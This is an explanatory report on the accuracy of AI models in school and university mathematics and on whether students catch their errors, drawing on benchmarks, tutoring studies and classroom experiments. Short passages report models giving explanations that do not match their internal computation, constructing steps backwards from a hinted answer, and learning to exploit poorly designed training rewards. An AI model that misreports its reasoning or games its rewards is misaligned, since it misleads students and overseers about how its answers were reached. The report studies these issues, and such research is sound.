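| o4-mini | 95 | 71.8 | 79.0 | 78.1 | 76.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 87 | 69.7 | 53.4 | 54.9 | 58.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79 | 64.7 | 38.7 | 48.9 | 46.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78 | 64.2 | 39.2 | 45.4 | – |
| GPT-4o | 40 | 34.5 | 9.3 | 16.8 | 35.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43 | 26.9 | 3.8 | 11.8 | – |

The researchers confirmed that the models could simplify each added expression to 1 when it stood alone, but GPT-4.1's score fell from 79% to 38.7% when such expressions were part of a problem. To solve such a problem, a model has to notice that part of a long line can be replaced, replace it everywhere it occurs, and copy the rest correctly.

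Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini scored about 20 points higher than every other model on the full benchmark. Shalyt and colleagues describe this as an apparent "regime shift", because the three were more robust than their seed scores would predict. All three write out long reasoning before they answer. DeepSeek-R1 is the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3, and its lead over DeepSeek-V3 grew from 16 points on the seeds to 33 on the full benchmark. This suggests that much of the robustness came from the reasoning, although the two models also differ in their training.

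Running code more than doubled GPT-4o's score and helped Gemini 2.0 Flash slightly, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini did worse with it. The researchers' explanation is that the problems the strongest models still get wrong are usually ones that a simple call to SymPy cannot solve either. SymPy alone scored 39.2% on the full benchmark and could not reduce two of the five harder expressions to 1. GPT-4o and the computer algebra systems each failed on one integral on their own, but GPT-4o solved it when told to simplify it by substitution and then pass it to Mathematica.

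The drop to 46.8% partly reflects the mix of problems. More than half of the benchmark's problems are variants with added expressions equal to 1. The researchers acknowledge that people rarely pose questions this way, though similar clutter does arise in the middle of long derivations. The models also date from 2024 and the first half of 2025. Only final answers counted, so readers cannot tell from the scores which line went wrong.

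### The written steps and the computation behind them

The steps in a solution may not describe how the model got its result. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines part of the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One path estimated the sum while a parallel path determined its last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done this, the model described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1.

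Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to develop its own method of doing sums in a single pass. A correct answer and a correct explanation can therefore come from separate skills. Similarly, a student who asks a chatbot why it dropped a t² may get a reasonable account of how a person would have made that mistake, rather than how the chatbot made it.

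Sometimes a model's written steps match its internal computation. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, the researchers could see the model computing the square root of 64 internally. But when a problem required the cosine of a large number, its written solution described a calculation that the researchers found no trace of. When given a hint about the answer, the model worked backwards to find intermediate steps that would lead to it. A student who types "I got 12, is that right?" gives the model the same kind of hint.

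This evidence comes from a few short prompts on one small model, and Anthropic says its method captures only a fraction of the total computation. The written algebra also affects the rest of the solution, because the model computes each new line from the text so far. But the text doesn't show what the model computes within a step. Sonnet 4.5 gave no working for the step that lost the t², so its solution shows where the error occurred but not why.

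### What training rewards

Developers can train a model's reasoning by rewarding its final answers or its intermediate steps. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines an outcome reward as 1 if a checker accepts the final answer and 0 otherwise. A process reward adds up separate scores for the intermediate steps. Outcome rewards are easy to compute at scale because a program can compare millions of answers, but they don't show which step caused a failure. Step scores are harder to collect, and a model can learn to exploit badly designed ones.

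An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, so a solution with a false step can still earn full reward. For example, crossing out the sixes in 16/64 is invalid but gives the correct answer, 1/4, and a system that checks only the final answer would reward it. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) reviews research in which rewarding final answers was enough to make those answers accurate, but getting the steps right required feedback on the steps too. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) adds that models rewarded only for outcomes can learn shortcuts such as memorised patterns, though step rewards can encourage needlessly long reasoning.

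*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), however, argues that rewarding checkable answers also encourages sound reasoning. Its evidence relies on another language model, which judged each chain of reasoning three times, so the evidence is only as reliable as those judgments. But the argument is plausible for routine algebra, where most wrong steps, including Sonnet 4.5's, lead to a wrong final answer, and the model loses its reward.

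Outcome rewards therefore probably explain few of the errors that reach the final answer. They matter more for the accuracy of individual steps, because they do not penalize mistakes that cancel out or a false justification added to a result the model reached some other way.

### Memorised patterns, bookkeeping or tokens?

Researchers disagree about the cause. One possible cause is the way software splits numbers into tokens. According to *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), tokenisers designed for ordinary text often split numbers in ways that obscure place value. GPT-5's tokeniser splits a long number into groups of three digits from the left, which may leave one or two digits at the end. Bie and colleagues found that GPT-5 added long numbers more accurately when their length was a multiple of three, and that Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o tended to misalign numbers by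 exactly three places. However, models that read one digit at a time made more alignment errors overall.

The splitting of numbers into tokens is a weak explanation for errors in school algebra. Most coefficients have one to three digits and would fit in a single token, and splitting numbers cannot explain a lost t² or a flipped sign. In ASyMOB, adding letters also lowered scores, even though a letter has no digits to split.

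Reliance on memorised patterns is a more likely explanation, at least for older models. When Shalyt and colleagues replaced every added letter with the number 1, the problem was mathematically the same as the original and the expressions were barely longer, but some models lost half of their accuracy or more. A model that was working through the mathematics would probably not be affected so much by this change. The researchers also showed three models the original problem and its answer beforehand. This raised GPT-4o's score by 27 points on the all-ones variants but by only about 5 on harder variants, so having seen a problem before helps mainly with near copies.

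Memorisation does not explain the results of the running-total task, where the lists were random and models still handled the first step almost perfectly. Nor does it explain another experiment, in which Raju and Netrapalli gave models an explicit procedure for the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, and relabelled the disks so that a memorised solution would not work. Although the models did not need to find a plan, their accuracy collapsed as the number of moves grew. *LEAD* (2026) also attributes failures on long tasks to errors that compound over simple steps, even when the plan is trivial or given.

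The best evidence that limited bookkeeping causes errors is that models make fewer of them when the bookkeeping is easier. Raju and Netrapalli had Gemini 2.5 Flash multiply long numbers by first rewriting them as polynomials, so that each digit had a power of x showing its place. With these labels, Flash did better than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt. Terms in algebra already have such labels, which may partly explain why models do well on short exercises. But a model must update the labels whenever it combines or cancels terms, and Sonnet 4.5 made its errors in those steps.

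Using a program for the arithmetic removes much of this work, but not all of it. Bie and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution still got some arithmetic wrong, either because it never ran the code or because it copied the result incorrectly.

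## How often AI solutions to school and calculus problems are wrong

In a study by Gupta and colleagues, GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, gave a wrong final answer to about 3% of algebra problems. When it tutored people through problems from the same source, about 25% of the conversations contained a mistake. An error rate for AI in mathematics is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the researchers counted and which model and settings they used.

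### Right answers and right steps

Final-answer accuracy is the share of problems on which the last line is correct, even if earlier steps are wrong. It is quick to measure because a program can compare the last line with an answer key. Step accuracy measures whether the written reasoning is correct. Some researchers calculate it as the share of solutions without a wrong step, others as the share of individual steps that are right. Both methods take much longer because somebody has to judge every line.

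Suppose a model writes 100 solutions to differentiation exercises, each with eight steps, and they turn out like this:

| Outcome | Solutions | Wrong steps |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, every step right | 90 | 0 |
| Right answer, two mistakes that cancel out | 2 | 4 |
| Right answer, one false step that later lines do not use | 4 | 4 |
| Wrong answer, caused by one wrong step | 4 | 4 |

Of the 100 solutions, 96 have the right final answer, but only 90 are right at every step. Step accuracy is therefore 90% when counted by solution, but 98.5% when counted by step, because only 12 of the 800 steps are wrong. A student who reads the solutions line by line will find an error in one out of ten, though only one in 25 has a wrong final answer.

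Mistakes in a worked solution can cancel out and leave a correct answer. For example, the derivative of (x² + 1)(x − 3) is 2x(x − 3) + (x² + 1). A model might expand this as 2x² + 6x + x² + 1, with the wrong sign on 6x, and then write the correct answer, 3x² − 6x + 1, on the next line. This could plausibly happen when a model has already found the answer in a hidden draft and then writes the solution out for the student.

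The error rate also depends on how strict the marker is. *AI Meets Mathematics Education* (2026) describes a small model tailored to one large university mathematics class. Reviewers judged 75.3% of its answers to students' questions fully correct and another 12% mostly correct. The error rate is therefore about 25% if mostly correct answers count as wrong, and 13% if they count as right. Only 64% of the answers were complete.

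The settings can change the error rate as much as the choice of measure does. On ASyMOB's original problems, DeepSeek-V3 got 22% wrong and its reasoning version, DeepSeek-R1, only 6%. A student on a free plan may get a smaller model or less reasoning than a subscriber, often without knowing it. Students also photograph problems that a benchmark would supply as clean typed text.

### An algebra tutor's problems

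Gupta and colleagues took their problems from Apprentice Tutors, an intelligent tutoring system for college algebra that covers topics such as radicals, factoring and logarithmic equations. The system generated five problems of each of 22 types, along with correct solutions. Gupta and colleagues gave all 110 problems to five OpenAI models, with some solved examples and an instruction to work step by step, and graded only the final answers.

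In the other half of the study, evaluators posed as students on 30 problems. They asked each model to tutor them without giving the answer away, and replied to its hints and questions. Two reviewers read all 150 conversations and independently judged whether everything the model had written was correct.

| Model | Right final answers, 110 problems | Right final answers, 30 dialogues | Fully correct dialogues, by reviewer |
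|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 85 | 27 | 14 and 16 |
| GPT-4 | 83 | 25 | 13 and 15 |
| GPT-4o | 107 | 28 | 21 and 24 |
| o1-mini | 101 | 26 | 17 and 13 |
| o1-preview | 94 | 27 | 22 and 15 |

Overall, the models got 85.5% of the final answers right when solving and almost 89% when tutoring, but only 56.6% of the dialogues were free of errors, so at least 48 of the 150 dialogues must have reached the right answer despite a mistake along the way. The reviewers recorded this pattern only six times in their list of recurring problems, so the list is evidently incomplete. Other problems on the list would annoy a student more. Four times a model reached a wrong conclusion and refused to accept the student's correct answer, and three times a model rejected correct intermediate steps.

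The reviewers also rated 90% of the dialogues as good tutoring. Their rubric covered clarity, feedback, support, strategy and encouragement, and a dialogue could score well on all of these and still contain algebra errors. GPT-4 had the fewest correct answers in both halves of the study, yet both reviewers rated 28 of its 30 dialogues highly.

The numbers have some problems. The two reviewers disagreed on at least 18 dialogues, seven of them with o1-preview. The paper reports their agreement as 0.82 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, but the counts in the table allow at most about 0.76. The automatic marking of the 110 problems also needed correction. Human checkers overruled GPT-4's verdicts 25 times, which is a lot when the models gave only 80 wrong answers. Some of the disputed pairs were equal, such as 2/4 and 0.5, but the paper also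 lists (3 + 6) × 2 and 3 + (6 × 2), which are not equal, since the first is 18 and the second is 15.

These flaws do not undermine the main finding, because the gap between right answers and error-free dialogues is far too wide for them to explain. The percentages are out of date, however, since the newest model in the study dates from September 2024. o1-preview also did worse than GPT-4o on the 110 problems, which would be surprising if the test had measured mathematical ability alone. With so few problems, GPT-4o's three wrong answers are compatible with a true error rate anywhere between about 0.6% and 8%.

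### Feedback on a statistics exam

A tutor also has to respond to what a student has written, and can get this wrong even when it has the correct solution. In *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?*, Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025) examined GPT-4's feedback on a mock exam in an introductory statistics course at LMU Munich. Seventy students took the exam in January 2024 on an online platform that sent GPT-4 their answers along with the questions, marking guidelines and correct solutions. The paper appeared in November 2025, but the version of GPT-4 was from June 2023.

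GPT-4 produced 2,389 pieces of feedback on 38 exercises, and 167 of them (6.99%) contained at least one error. Most of these (137) were responses to wrong answers, where students needed an explanation, and the other 30 were responses to correct answers. Since slightly more than half of all the answers were wrong, the error rate was about 11% for feedback on wrong answers and 2.6% for feedback on correct ones. A higher rate is expected for wrong answers because the feedback has to explain something rather than just confirm the answer.

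Two repeated mistakes produced 64 of the 167 errors. One exercise introduced a new table of data, and in 34 cases GPT-4 kept using the old one and gave the wrong quartiles. In another 30 cases, it explained a variable that recorded whether a household had children (1 for yes, 0 for no) as the number of children. The error rate averaged 7% but varied a good deal between exercises, and 13 of the 38 had no errors. An instructor who tried out a few exercises beforehand could easily have picked ones without errors.

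Some errors were easy to spot. Ten students wrote correctly that people spend 0.3021 euros more on holidays for each additional euro of household income, but GPT-4's feedback marked the answer wrong and gave 30 cents as the correct one. The model solution was in cents, which the exercise had not required. In a question about dog and cat owners, the feedback mentioned birds and fish.

Other errors were harder for a beginner to see. There are two valid ways to calculate chi-squared, a measure of how strongly two categories are related. In 14 cases GPT-4 printed the shorter formula from the model solution but then explained the longer method, which starts by calculating the values expected if there were no relationship. Each statement may be true, but a student would not be able to match the explanation to the formula. In eight pieces of feedback, GPT-4 confused ordinal variables, whose categories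 have an order, with nominal ones, whose categories do not.

Herklotz and colleagues counted anything likely to confuse a first-semester student as an error, including odd German words, which raises the error rate. But only one of them read all 2,389 pieces, and the second reader checked only those the first had flagged, so the count omits errors the first reader missed.

The 7% error rate is per message, whereas Gupta and colleagues' 43% is the share of dialogues with a mistake, so the two figures are not directly comparable. If a conversation has ten messages from the model and each has an independent 7% chance of containing an error, about 48% of conversations (0.93¹⁰) will be free of errors, slightly worse than the 56.6% for the algebra dialogues. The two studies may well describe similar levels of reliability, though real errors come in clusters and the ten-message length is only illustrative.

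Eedi's *AI empowers the teacher so they can help more children* reports on a British school trial of LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching, in which 0.1% of 3,617 messages contained factual errors. By the same calculation, 99% of ten-message conversations would contain no factual errors at that rate. "Factual error" is a narrower category than the one used in Munich, so the improvement over Munich is probably a little smaller than it looks.

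### Accuracy in late 2026

The strongest models now get nearly everything right on school-level benchmarks, so these benchmarks are no longer very informative about them. They also solve research problems. In October 2026 Chandra and colleagues introduced *TheoPhysEval*, a set of 50 unpublished calculations from theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert up to about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got the right final answer on 49. It seems very unlikely that a model capable of this would often make slips such as losing a t² in a first-year exercise.

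Several of GPT-6 Astra's answers were first marked wrong, but the errors turned out to be in the human solutions. As models improve, mistakes in the answer key account for a larger share of their apparent errors. Suppose an answer key is wrong on 2% of 1,000 problems and a model is wrong on 1%. They will disagree on about 30 problems, and the key will be at fault in about 20 of them. A published error rate of 3% would then be three times the true rate. When a strong model seems to fail a few percent of easy questions, it makes sense to check the marking first.

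Small tests also can't show that a model's error rate is very low. As a rule of thumb, a model that makes no mistakes on n problems could still have a true error rate of up to about 3/n. The derivative benchmark became too easy for the best models of 2025 after about 60 expressions, but a perfect score on 60 expressions is compatible with an error rate of 5%. By a similar calculation, one failure in 50 is compatible with a true rate of about 10%. To show that a model errs less than once in 1,000 exercises, a researcher would need around 3,000 exercises solved without a mistake and an equally accurate answer key.

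The physics result also depended on giving the model plenty of time and computation. GPT-6 Astra's calculations cost almost $3 each on average, and no company is likely to spend that on every homework question from a free user. Homework is far easier and needs much less computation, but the result still shows what the best model could do under those conditions, which are quite different from those behind a quick reply on a teenager's phone.

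### Accurate answers and good tutoring

On 1 December 2026, Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* reported a study that found AI mathematics teaching "fast and largely accurate" but less effective than one-to-one tuition from a person. Tes' *AI tutors 'less effective' than humans for teaching maths* (2026) adds that one AI tool struggled to give students high-quality feedback. The researchers called the evidence for AI tutors "lacking" while the British government was planning to provide them to disadvantaged students.

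"Largely accurate" is too vague to compare precisely with the percentages from other studies, but it is broadly consistent with them. If the AI tutors mostly got the mathematics right and still taught less well, wrong algebra was probably not the main reason, and removing the remaining errors would not close the gap.

Other evidence suggests that solving and teaching are separate skills. Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *From Solver to Tutor*, tested language models on both, using mathematics from kindergarten to eighth grade. The general version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B solved 82.2% of problems and the version specialised in mathematics solved 83.2%, but the general version scored 58.3 on tutoring and the mathematical one 30.8. Gemini 2.0 Flash was the best solver in the main comparison, at 91.2%, but scored 41.1 on tutoring, compared with 73.1 for DeepSeek-V3. The tutoring scores measure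 how often Gemini 2.0 Flash, acting as the judge, preferred a model's reply to a reference reply. Human experts agreed with about 90% of its verdicts on a sample that had replies from three other models but none of its own.

*StudentBench* (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion than the Cambridge study. It compared human tutors with 13 AI tutors, some much weaker than the best available, on preparing students for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school. The average improvement was practically the same, with the AI tutors 0.58 percentage points behind (90% confidence interval from 2.18 points behind to 1.03 points ahead). In three of the four quantitative areas, the best AI tutor was ahead of the human average. This comparison favours AI, because the best of 13 tutors will usually look good partly by luck, and a different one came first in each area.

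The two results need not conflict. People preparing for graduate school have already studied most of the mathematics on the test and can presumably learn more from an imperfect explanation than a child who is new to the topic. *StudentBench* measured improvement, not correctness. It shows that any mistakes the AI tutors made did not leave their students behind those taught by humans, but it does not show that the mistakes were few.

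### Where errors remain

Small models are the clearest remaining source of errors. Companies use them because they are fast and cheap, and a school can run one on its own computers. Shi and colleagues gave models a school problem followed by two harder questions that built on it, keeping the model's earlier replies in the conversation. In a separate task, the models had to find and correct the mistakes in a student's solution. The table shows the percentage of correct answers to the last question in the first task and of correct solutions in the second.

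| Model | Last question | Corrected solution |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 91.2 | 96.7 |
| GPT-4o | 84.1 | 90.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 82.2 | 89.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 79.4 | 84.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.0 | 73.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.1 | 55.9 |

The two Qwen models offer the fairest comparison because they belong to the same family and differ mainly in size (72 billion and 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model). On the last questions, which were for children aged 14 and under, the smaller model got 29% wrong and the larger 18%. Llama 3.1 8B got half wrong.

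The study came out in March 2026, but its models date from 2024 and early 2025, and small models have improved since then. Some apparent errors may be mistakes in the answer key. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote most of the follow-up questions, and although the researchers checked the answers, a model has an advantage on questions it wrote. The ranking by size is probably more reliable than the percentages.

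The ASyMOB results suggest that even the better models can still make mistakes in long algebra. A teacher who tests a chatbot on ten textbook derivatives will learn little about how it handles a page of partial fractions.

When a student submits a photograph, the model can misread the problem before it does any mathematics. Suppose the photograph shows (x² + 1)(x − 3) and the model reads the 3 as an 8. It then applies the product rule and gets 3x² − 16x + 1, the correct derivative of (x² + 1)(x − 8). Step accuracy is perfect even though the answer is useless to the student. Longer reasoning about the algebra will not help if the model never looks at the picture again, and a computer algebra system given the misread expression will confirm the result. The mistake is visible only where the solution restates the problem, which a student has little reason to read.

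## Whether students notice wrong solutions

A student who reads an error in an AI solution may catch it or carry it into the homework. Uptake means accepting and using an AI solution, whether it is right or wrong. Students can misjudge a solution by judging a wrong one to be correct (false acceptance) or a correct one to be wrong (false rejection). The evidence on false acceptance varies widely. In a 2025 study, learners reported only about 15% of a chatbot's errors, but in a 2026 study, students rejected 92% of the wrong solutions they saw.

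### A statistics chatbot with planted errors

In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (2025), Li, Song and colleagues studied people learning introductory statistics with a chatbot programmed to make specific factual errors. The 177 participants were college students and adult learners, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025). They worked through practice problems in a setting like an online course, where they could ask the chatbot for help, use an online textbook or search the web. A button under every reply let them report a problem, and the researchers paid a small bonus for reports.

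Learners had on average only about a 15% chance of reporting an error. Those who saw errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% on the same problems for those whose chatbot made no errors.

Some learners may have noticed an error without reporting it, so 15% could understate how many noticed. The practice scores are a useful second measure, because an error that a learner noticed should not have lowered the score. A fall from 60% to 30% is a loss of half the correct answers, and a fall from 66% to 25% is a loss of 62%. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the errors misled at least half of the learners who would have answered correctly.

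The study was quasi-experimental, meaning that chance alone did not decide which students saw the errors. The groups may have differed in other ways, and the estimated effect depends on how well the analysis adjusted for those differences. They seem unlikely to explain a gap of 30 points or more, but they could have made the measured gap too large or too small. Li and colleagues also found that undetected errors harmed learning outcomes and lowered self-efficacy, a person's belief in their own ability to succeed. Some learners may have blamed themselves when the chatbot's explanation did not fit the problem.

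When the researchers asked participants why they had not checked the chatbot's replies, some said they looked a reply up only if it conflicted with what they already knew. This saves time for someone who knows the subject, but a beginner with little or mistaken knowledge may see no conflict. Others assumed the chatbot was more likely to be right than they were, especially when the topic was new to them. Participants with less trust in the chatbot correctly reported its errors more often.

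People with less chatbot experience and people whose first language was not English were less likely to report errors. The errors lowered practice scores most among women and among people with less prior knowledge of statistics. Failing to report errors and being misled by them are therefore at least partly separate problems, and a product that only made reporting easier might not help the learners whose scores fell most.

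### Four physics solutions from GPT-5.1

Deutsch and Oca (2026) found much more reassuring results in *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*. They surveyed 38 engineering students who had taken or were taking a course in mechanics or in electricity and magnetism. Each student saw four multiple-choice physics questions, each with an answer and a short explanation by OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Two of the four solutions were wrong, and the students decided whether each one was correct.

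| Question | GPT-5.1's solution | Students accepting it | Students rejecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanics 1 | Wrong | 2 | 36 |
| Mechanics 2 | Right | 34 | 4 |
| Electricity and magnetism 1 | Wrong | 4 | 34 |
| Electricity and magnetism 2 | Right | 26 | 12 |

The false acceptance rate was 7.9% (6 of 76 judgements) and the false rejection rate was 21.1% (16 of 76), so these students were more likely to reject a right solution than to accept a wrong one. Deutsch and Oca report this correctly in their discussion but contradict it elsewhere in the paper. In their results, they write that students were worse at rejecting wrong solutions than at accepting right ones, and they conclude that students "do not reliably detect" wrong solutions.

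Students who used AI more often judged the solutions less accurately. The correlation was −0.364, where 0 would mean no relationship and −1 would mean that the most frequent users always scored lowest. The paper presents this as evidence that frequent users are worse at detecting AI errors. However, the score counted all four judgements, and most of the wrong judgements were rejections of correct solutions, so the finding does not show that frequent users were more likely to accept wrong ones. It is also based on only 38 people and four questions. Li and colleagues found that people with less chatbot experience reported fewer errors, which suggests the opposite, so it remains unclear whether experience with AI helps students notice errors.

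Students' confidence was also a poor guide to their accuracy. They were highly confident in most of their judgements, right or wrong, including several of the six false acceptances. Students who considered themselves good at spotting AI errors tended to score slightly lower, although this could easily be due to chance.

Deutsch and Oca gave GPT-5.1 screenshots of 20 mechanics questions and 26 electricity and magnetism questions from two standard tests of basic physics concepts. They asked each question 100 times and allowed the model to reply only with a letter. It answered 76% of the mechanics questions and 57% of the electricity and magnetism questions correctly. On some questions it chose the same wrong letter every time, so a student who asked again to check the answer would have received the same mistake. These scores reflect how well the model reads diagrams and understands physics,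 and are only weak evidence of how accurately it does algebra.

### Why the two results differ

Deutsch and Oca's students only had to judge solutions, while Li and colleagues' learners were trying to solve practice problems, and checking each reply slowed them down. The bonus gave these learners a reason to look for errors, but they had no indication of which replies to doubt.

The groups also differed in prior knowledge. The engineering students had already studied the physics and could answer a multiple-choice question themselves, so they had an immediate reason for suspicion if GPT-5.1 chose a different answer. The statistics learners saw false statements in explanations of material they were still learning, and they often had no answer of their own to compare.

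A study of primary school pupils suggests that whether they notice wrong solutions depends on both the task and their own knowledge. In *When the robotic Maths tutor is wrong*, Helal, Holthaus and colleagues had a robot read out GPT-3.5's answers to mathematics questions for 77 British pupils aged about 7 to 11. The pupils wrote down their own answers first and then rated the robot's. They recognised 72% of the wrong answers as wrong. They recognised 81% when they had solved the question correctly themselves, and the counts in the paper imply 64% when they had not. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but that matters less here because the study measured what the children noticed. The robot apologised and gave the right answer after each mistake, so the pupils soon learned that it was often wrong.

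Students using a strong model in late 2026 learn to be less suspicious of its solutions. Suppose a model gets 1% of its solutions wrong and a student judges them at the rates Deutsch and Oca found. Out of 1,000 solutions, the student would reject about nine of the ten wrong ones and 209 of the 990 correct ones, so only about one rejection in 24 would be justified. Few students would keep rechecking after so many false alarms, and as they became less suspicious they would probably miss more errors. The low false acceptance rate in the survey is therefore unlikely to carry over to everyday use.

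### Fewer errors, but harder to find

Students can miss errors even when they know a solution contains some. *VArsity* (Talkington and Molzahn, 2025) describes exams in a power engineering course at Georgia Tech in which students had to find, explain and correct the mistakes in a ChatGPT solution. The autumn 2023 solution came from GPT-4 and contained nearly a dozen significant errors, including a value wrong by a factor of about a thousand. Of the 28 students, 21 found all or nearly all of the errors.

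In spring 2025 the solution came from OpenAI's o1 and contained only three errors. Of the 30 students, 11 found all three, five found two, seven found one, and seven found none. The two exams used different problems and students, so the comparison is rough. Still, the newer solution was better in most respects, which seems to have made its errors harder to find.

o1's main error was in its strategy. The task was to choose two electrical components so that the largest mismatch over a range of loads was as small as possible. o1 made the mismatch zero at both ends of the range, which left a mismatch of 48 units in the middle. Making it zero a quarter and three quarters of the way along would have halved the largest mismatch to 24. Most of o1's calculations after the wrong choice were correct, so a student who checked only the arithmetic would have found little to object to.

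One student solved the problem before looking at o1's solution, got the same wrong answer, and was unsure what to do. Comparing a solution with one's own attempt is normally a good check, but it fails when both contain the same mistake. This could happen in calculus too, since chatbots and students make many of the same algebra errors. OpenAI's next model, o3, got both years' problems of this type essentially right.

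*Evaluating Student Concept Mastery through Critical Analysis of AI-Generated Engineering Mechanics Solutions* (Rape, 2026) reports better results with a similar exam format. Twenty-four students in a strength of materials course averaged 21.2 points out of 25 for critiquing solutions by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 19.1 for solving ordinary problems. Rape had explained the format ten days before the exam. The marks also covered students' explanations and corrections, so they do not show how often students noticed errors. Students did worse at critiquing on only one question, for which Rape considered the AI solution fundamentally flawed.

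Rape's material also shows how hard it is to prepare such a test. The prompt told Claude to include several errors and list them separately. One item on a printed list contrasts a supposedly wrong equation,

−F_CD·a + 2Pa − 4F_AB·a = 0,

with a supposedly correct one,

F_CD·a − 2Pa + 4F_AB·a = 0.

The second is the first multiplied by −1, so the two are equivalent and the sign convention was wrongly listed as an error. A student who saw nothing wrong with it would have been right.

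### What makes a wrong step convincing

A chatbot's wrong line usually has the same neat layout and confident wording as the lines around it, without the hesitation or crossing-out that may precede a doubtful step in a student's handwritten work. Tiffany Li, the lead researcher on the statistics study, told Stevens News that eloquent, confident replies make chatbots seem competent, "and that induces trust". A human tutor would rarely explain a topic fluently without understanding it, so fluency is a reasonable sign of competence. It is a much weaker sign in a language model, which can write a false line as fluently as a true one.

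Errors are harder to notice in longer solutions. If a twelve-line solution has one false step, a careful reader confirms the other eleven, and each confirmation makes the next check seem less necessary. In a follow-up paper, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) list cognitive overload among the reasons learners miss errors, along with excessive trust and a preference for short-term gains. But a very short solution can be just as hard to check if it leaves out the line containing the mistake.

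An error is also more convincing when the material around it is correct. In the primary school study, some of the robot's answers were only partly right, mostly because a correct answer came with a wrong explanation. According to the counts in Helal and colleagues' chart, pupils rated these answers as correct 44% of the time and as wrong only 35% of the time. They were far better at recognising completely wrong answers. Pupils would presumably have the same difficulty with a worked solution that has a correct final answer but a false step.

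The missing t² in Sonnet 4.5's derivative is a single-line example of this. When the model turned −3/(64t⁴) − 16/(64t⁴) into −19/(64t⁴), the denominators matched and the addition was right, so a student could check the line properly and still miss the error. To find it, the student has to go back one line and check whether 16/(64t⁴) equals 1/(4t²). Students who are comfortable with algebraic fractions might do this automatically, but others may never think to.

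People who lack the knowledge to check a solution sometimes accept a wrong one. *Evaluating Language Models for Mathematics through Interactions*, a 2023 study of older models, reports cases in which participants first said they had low confidence that they could solve a problem alone, then rated a wrong AI answer as completely correct. It does not show how common such cases were.

Students who can't check a solution mathematically often judge it by how familiar it looks. The students interviewed for *From Answer Generators to Reasoning Facilitators* (2026) rejected even correct AI solutions if the methods were unfamiliar or outside the syllabus. This is sensible when they want to write something a teacher will accept, but it doesn't help them catch simplification errors, such as a lost power or a flipped sign, because the lines containing them use only algebra that students have seen for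 years.

### Students working with calculus solutions

*From ChatGPT to classroom learning* (Borges, Caridade and colleagues, 2026) is the classroom study closest to calculus homework. It covered 127 students in a first-year mathematics course for business management in Portugal in autumn 2024. The students worked in 32 groups on an integral that required partial fractions, a method of splitting a complicated fraction into simpler ones before integrating. They had not yet learned the method, and they could use any AI tools but got no help from the teacher.

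Only five groups (15.6%) produced a correct or mostly correct solution. Thirteen made errors that the researchers classed as minor, and 14 made significant ones. Students often scrolled past the explanation to the final expression. One group said that the result looked complicated, "but the steps make sense. Just write it down".

The 15.6% does not measure how often AI was wrong or how many students noticed errors. The tools included Wolfram Alpha and Photomath as well as ChatGPT, and the researchers did not separate wrong output from careless copying. Their marking scheme also gave credit for intermediate steps and justification, so a group that copied a correct answer without the working could still lose many points.

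Another group tried two apps, got different results and could not tell which was valid. Borges and colleagues treat the results as conflicting, but correct answers to an integral can look quite different. For example, two correct results for the integral of 1/(x² − 1) are

½ ln|x − 1| − ½ ln|x + 1| and ½ ln|(x − 1)/(x + 1)|.

A student who does not recognise that two expressions are equivalent may reject a correct answer or give up on checking. Comparing answers from two tools helps only if the student can tell whether they are equivalent.

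The Portuguese students were not especially confident in the solutions they handed in. After using the tools, only 14.2% felt confident that they could solve a similar problem, and 27.5% were satisfied with their understanding of the solution. A student with a deadline and no better answer may copy a solution despite doubting it, and would learn nothing new from a warning that AI can be wrong.

Suárez and González (2026), in *Students' Validation Criteria for AI-Generated Physics Solutions*, found that 20 trainee physics teachers in Uruguay were much more cautious. The trainees first wrote down how they would judge a classmate's solution, then spent about 75 minutes in small groups on an integration problem about the electric field of a charged rod. Each trainee then asked a chatbot for a solution. Seventeen used GPT-5.4 mini and three used Gemini 3 Flash, and all 20 chatbot solutions were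 correct.

After one reading, none of the trainees accepted the solution outright. Sixteen leaned towards accepting it but wanted to check something, and four did not accept it. Their reasons depended on how much of the problem they had solved themselves. The eight who had solved at least part of it looked at signs, units and the logic of the method. The other 12 had trouble following the mathematics, and one wrote, "Since I do not understand the integration steps, I cannot accept the solution". Ten of those 12 still leaned towards accepting the solution.

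The activity had prepared the trainees to be careful and, as Suárez and González point out, does not describe what students do on their own. Because every solution was correct, it also cannot show whether the checks the trainees proposed would have caught an error. It does show that caution is different from the ability to judge a solution, because a student who doubts every line but cannot follow any of them is no closer to finding a missing t².

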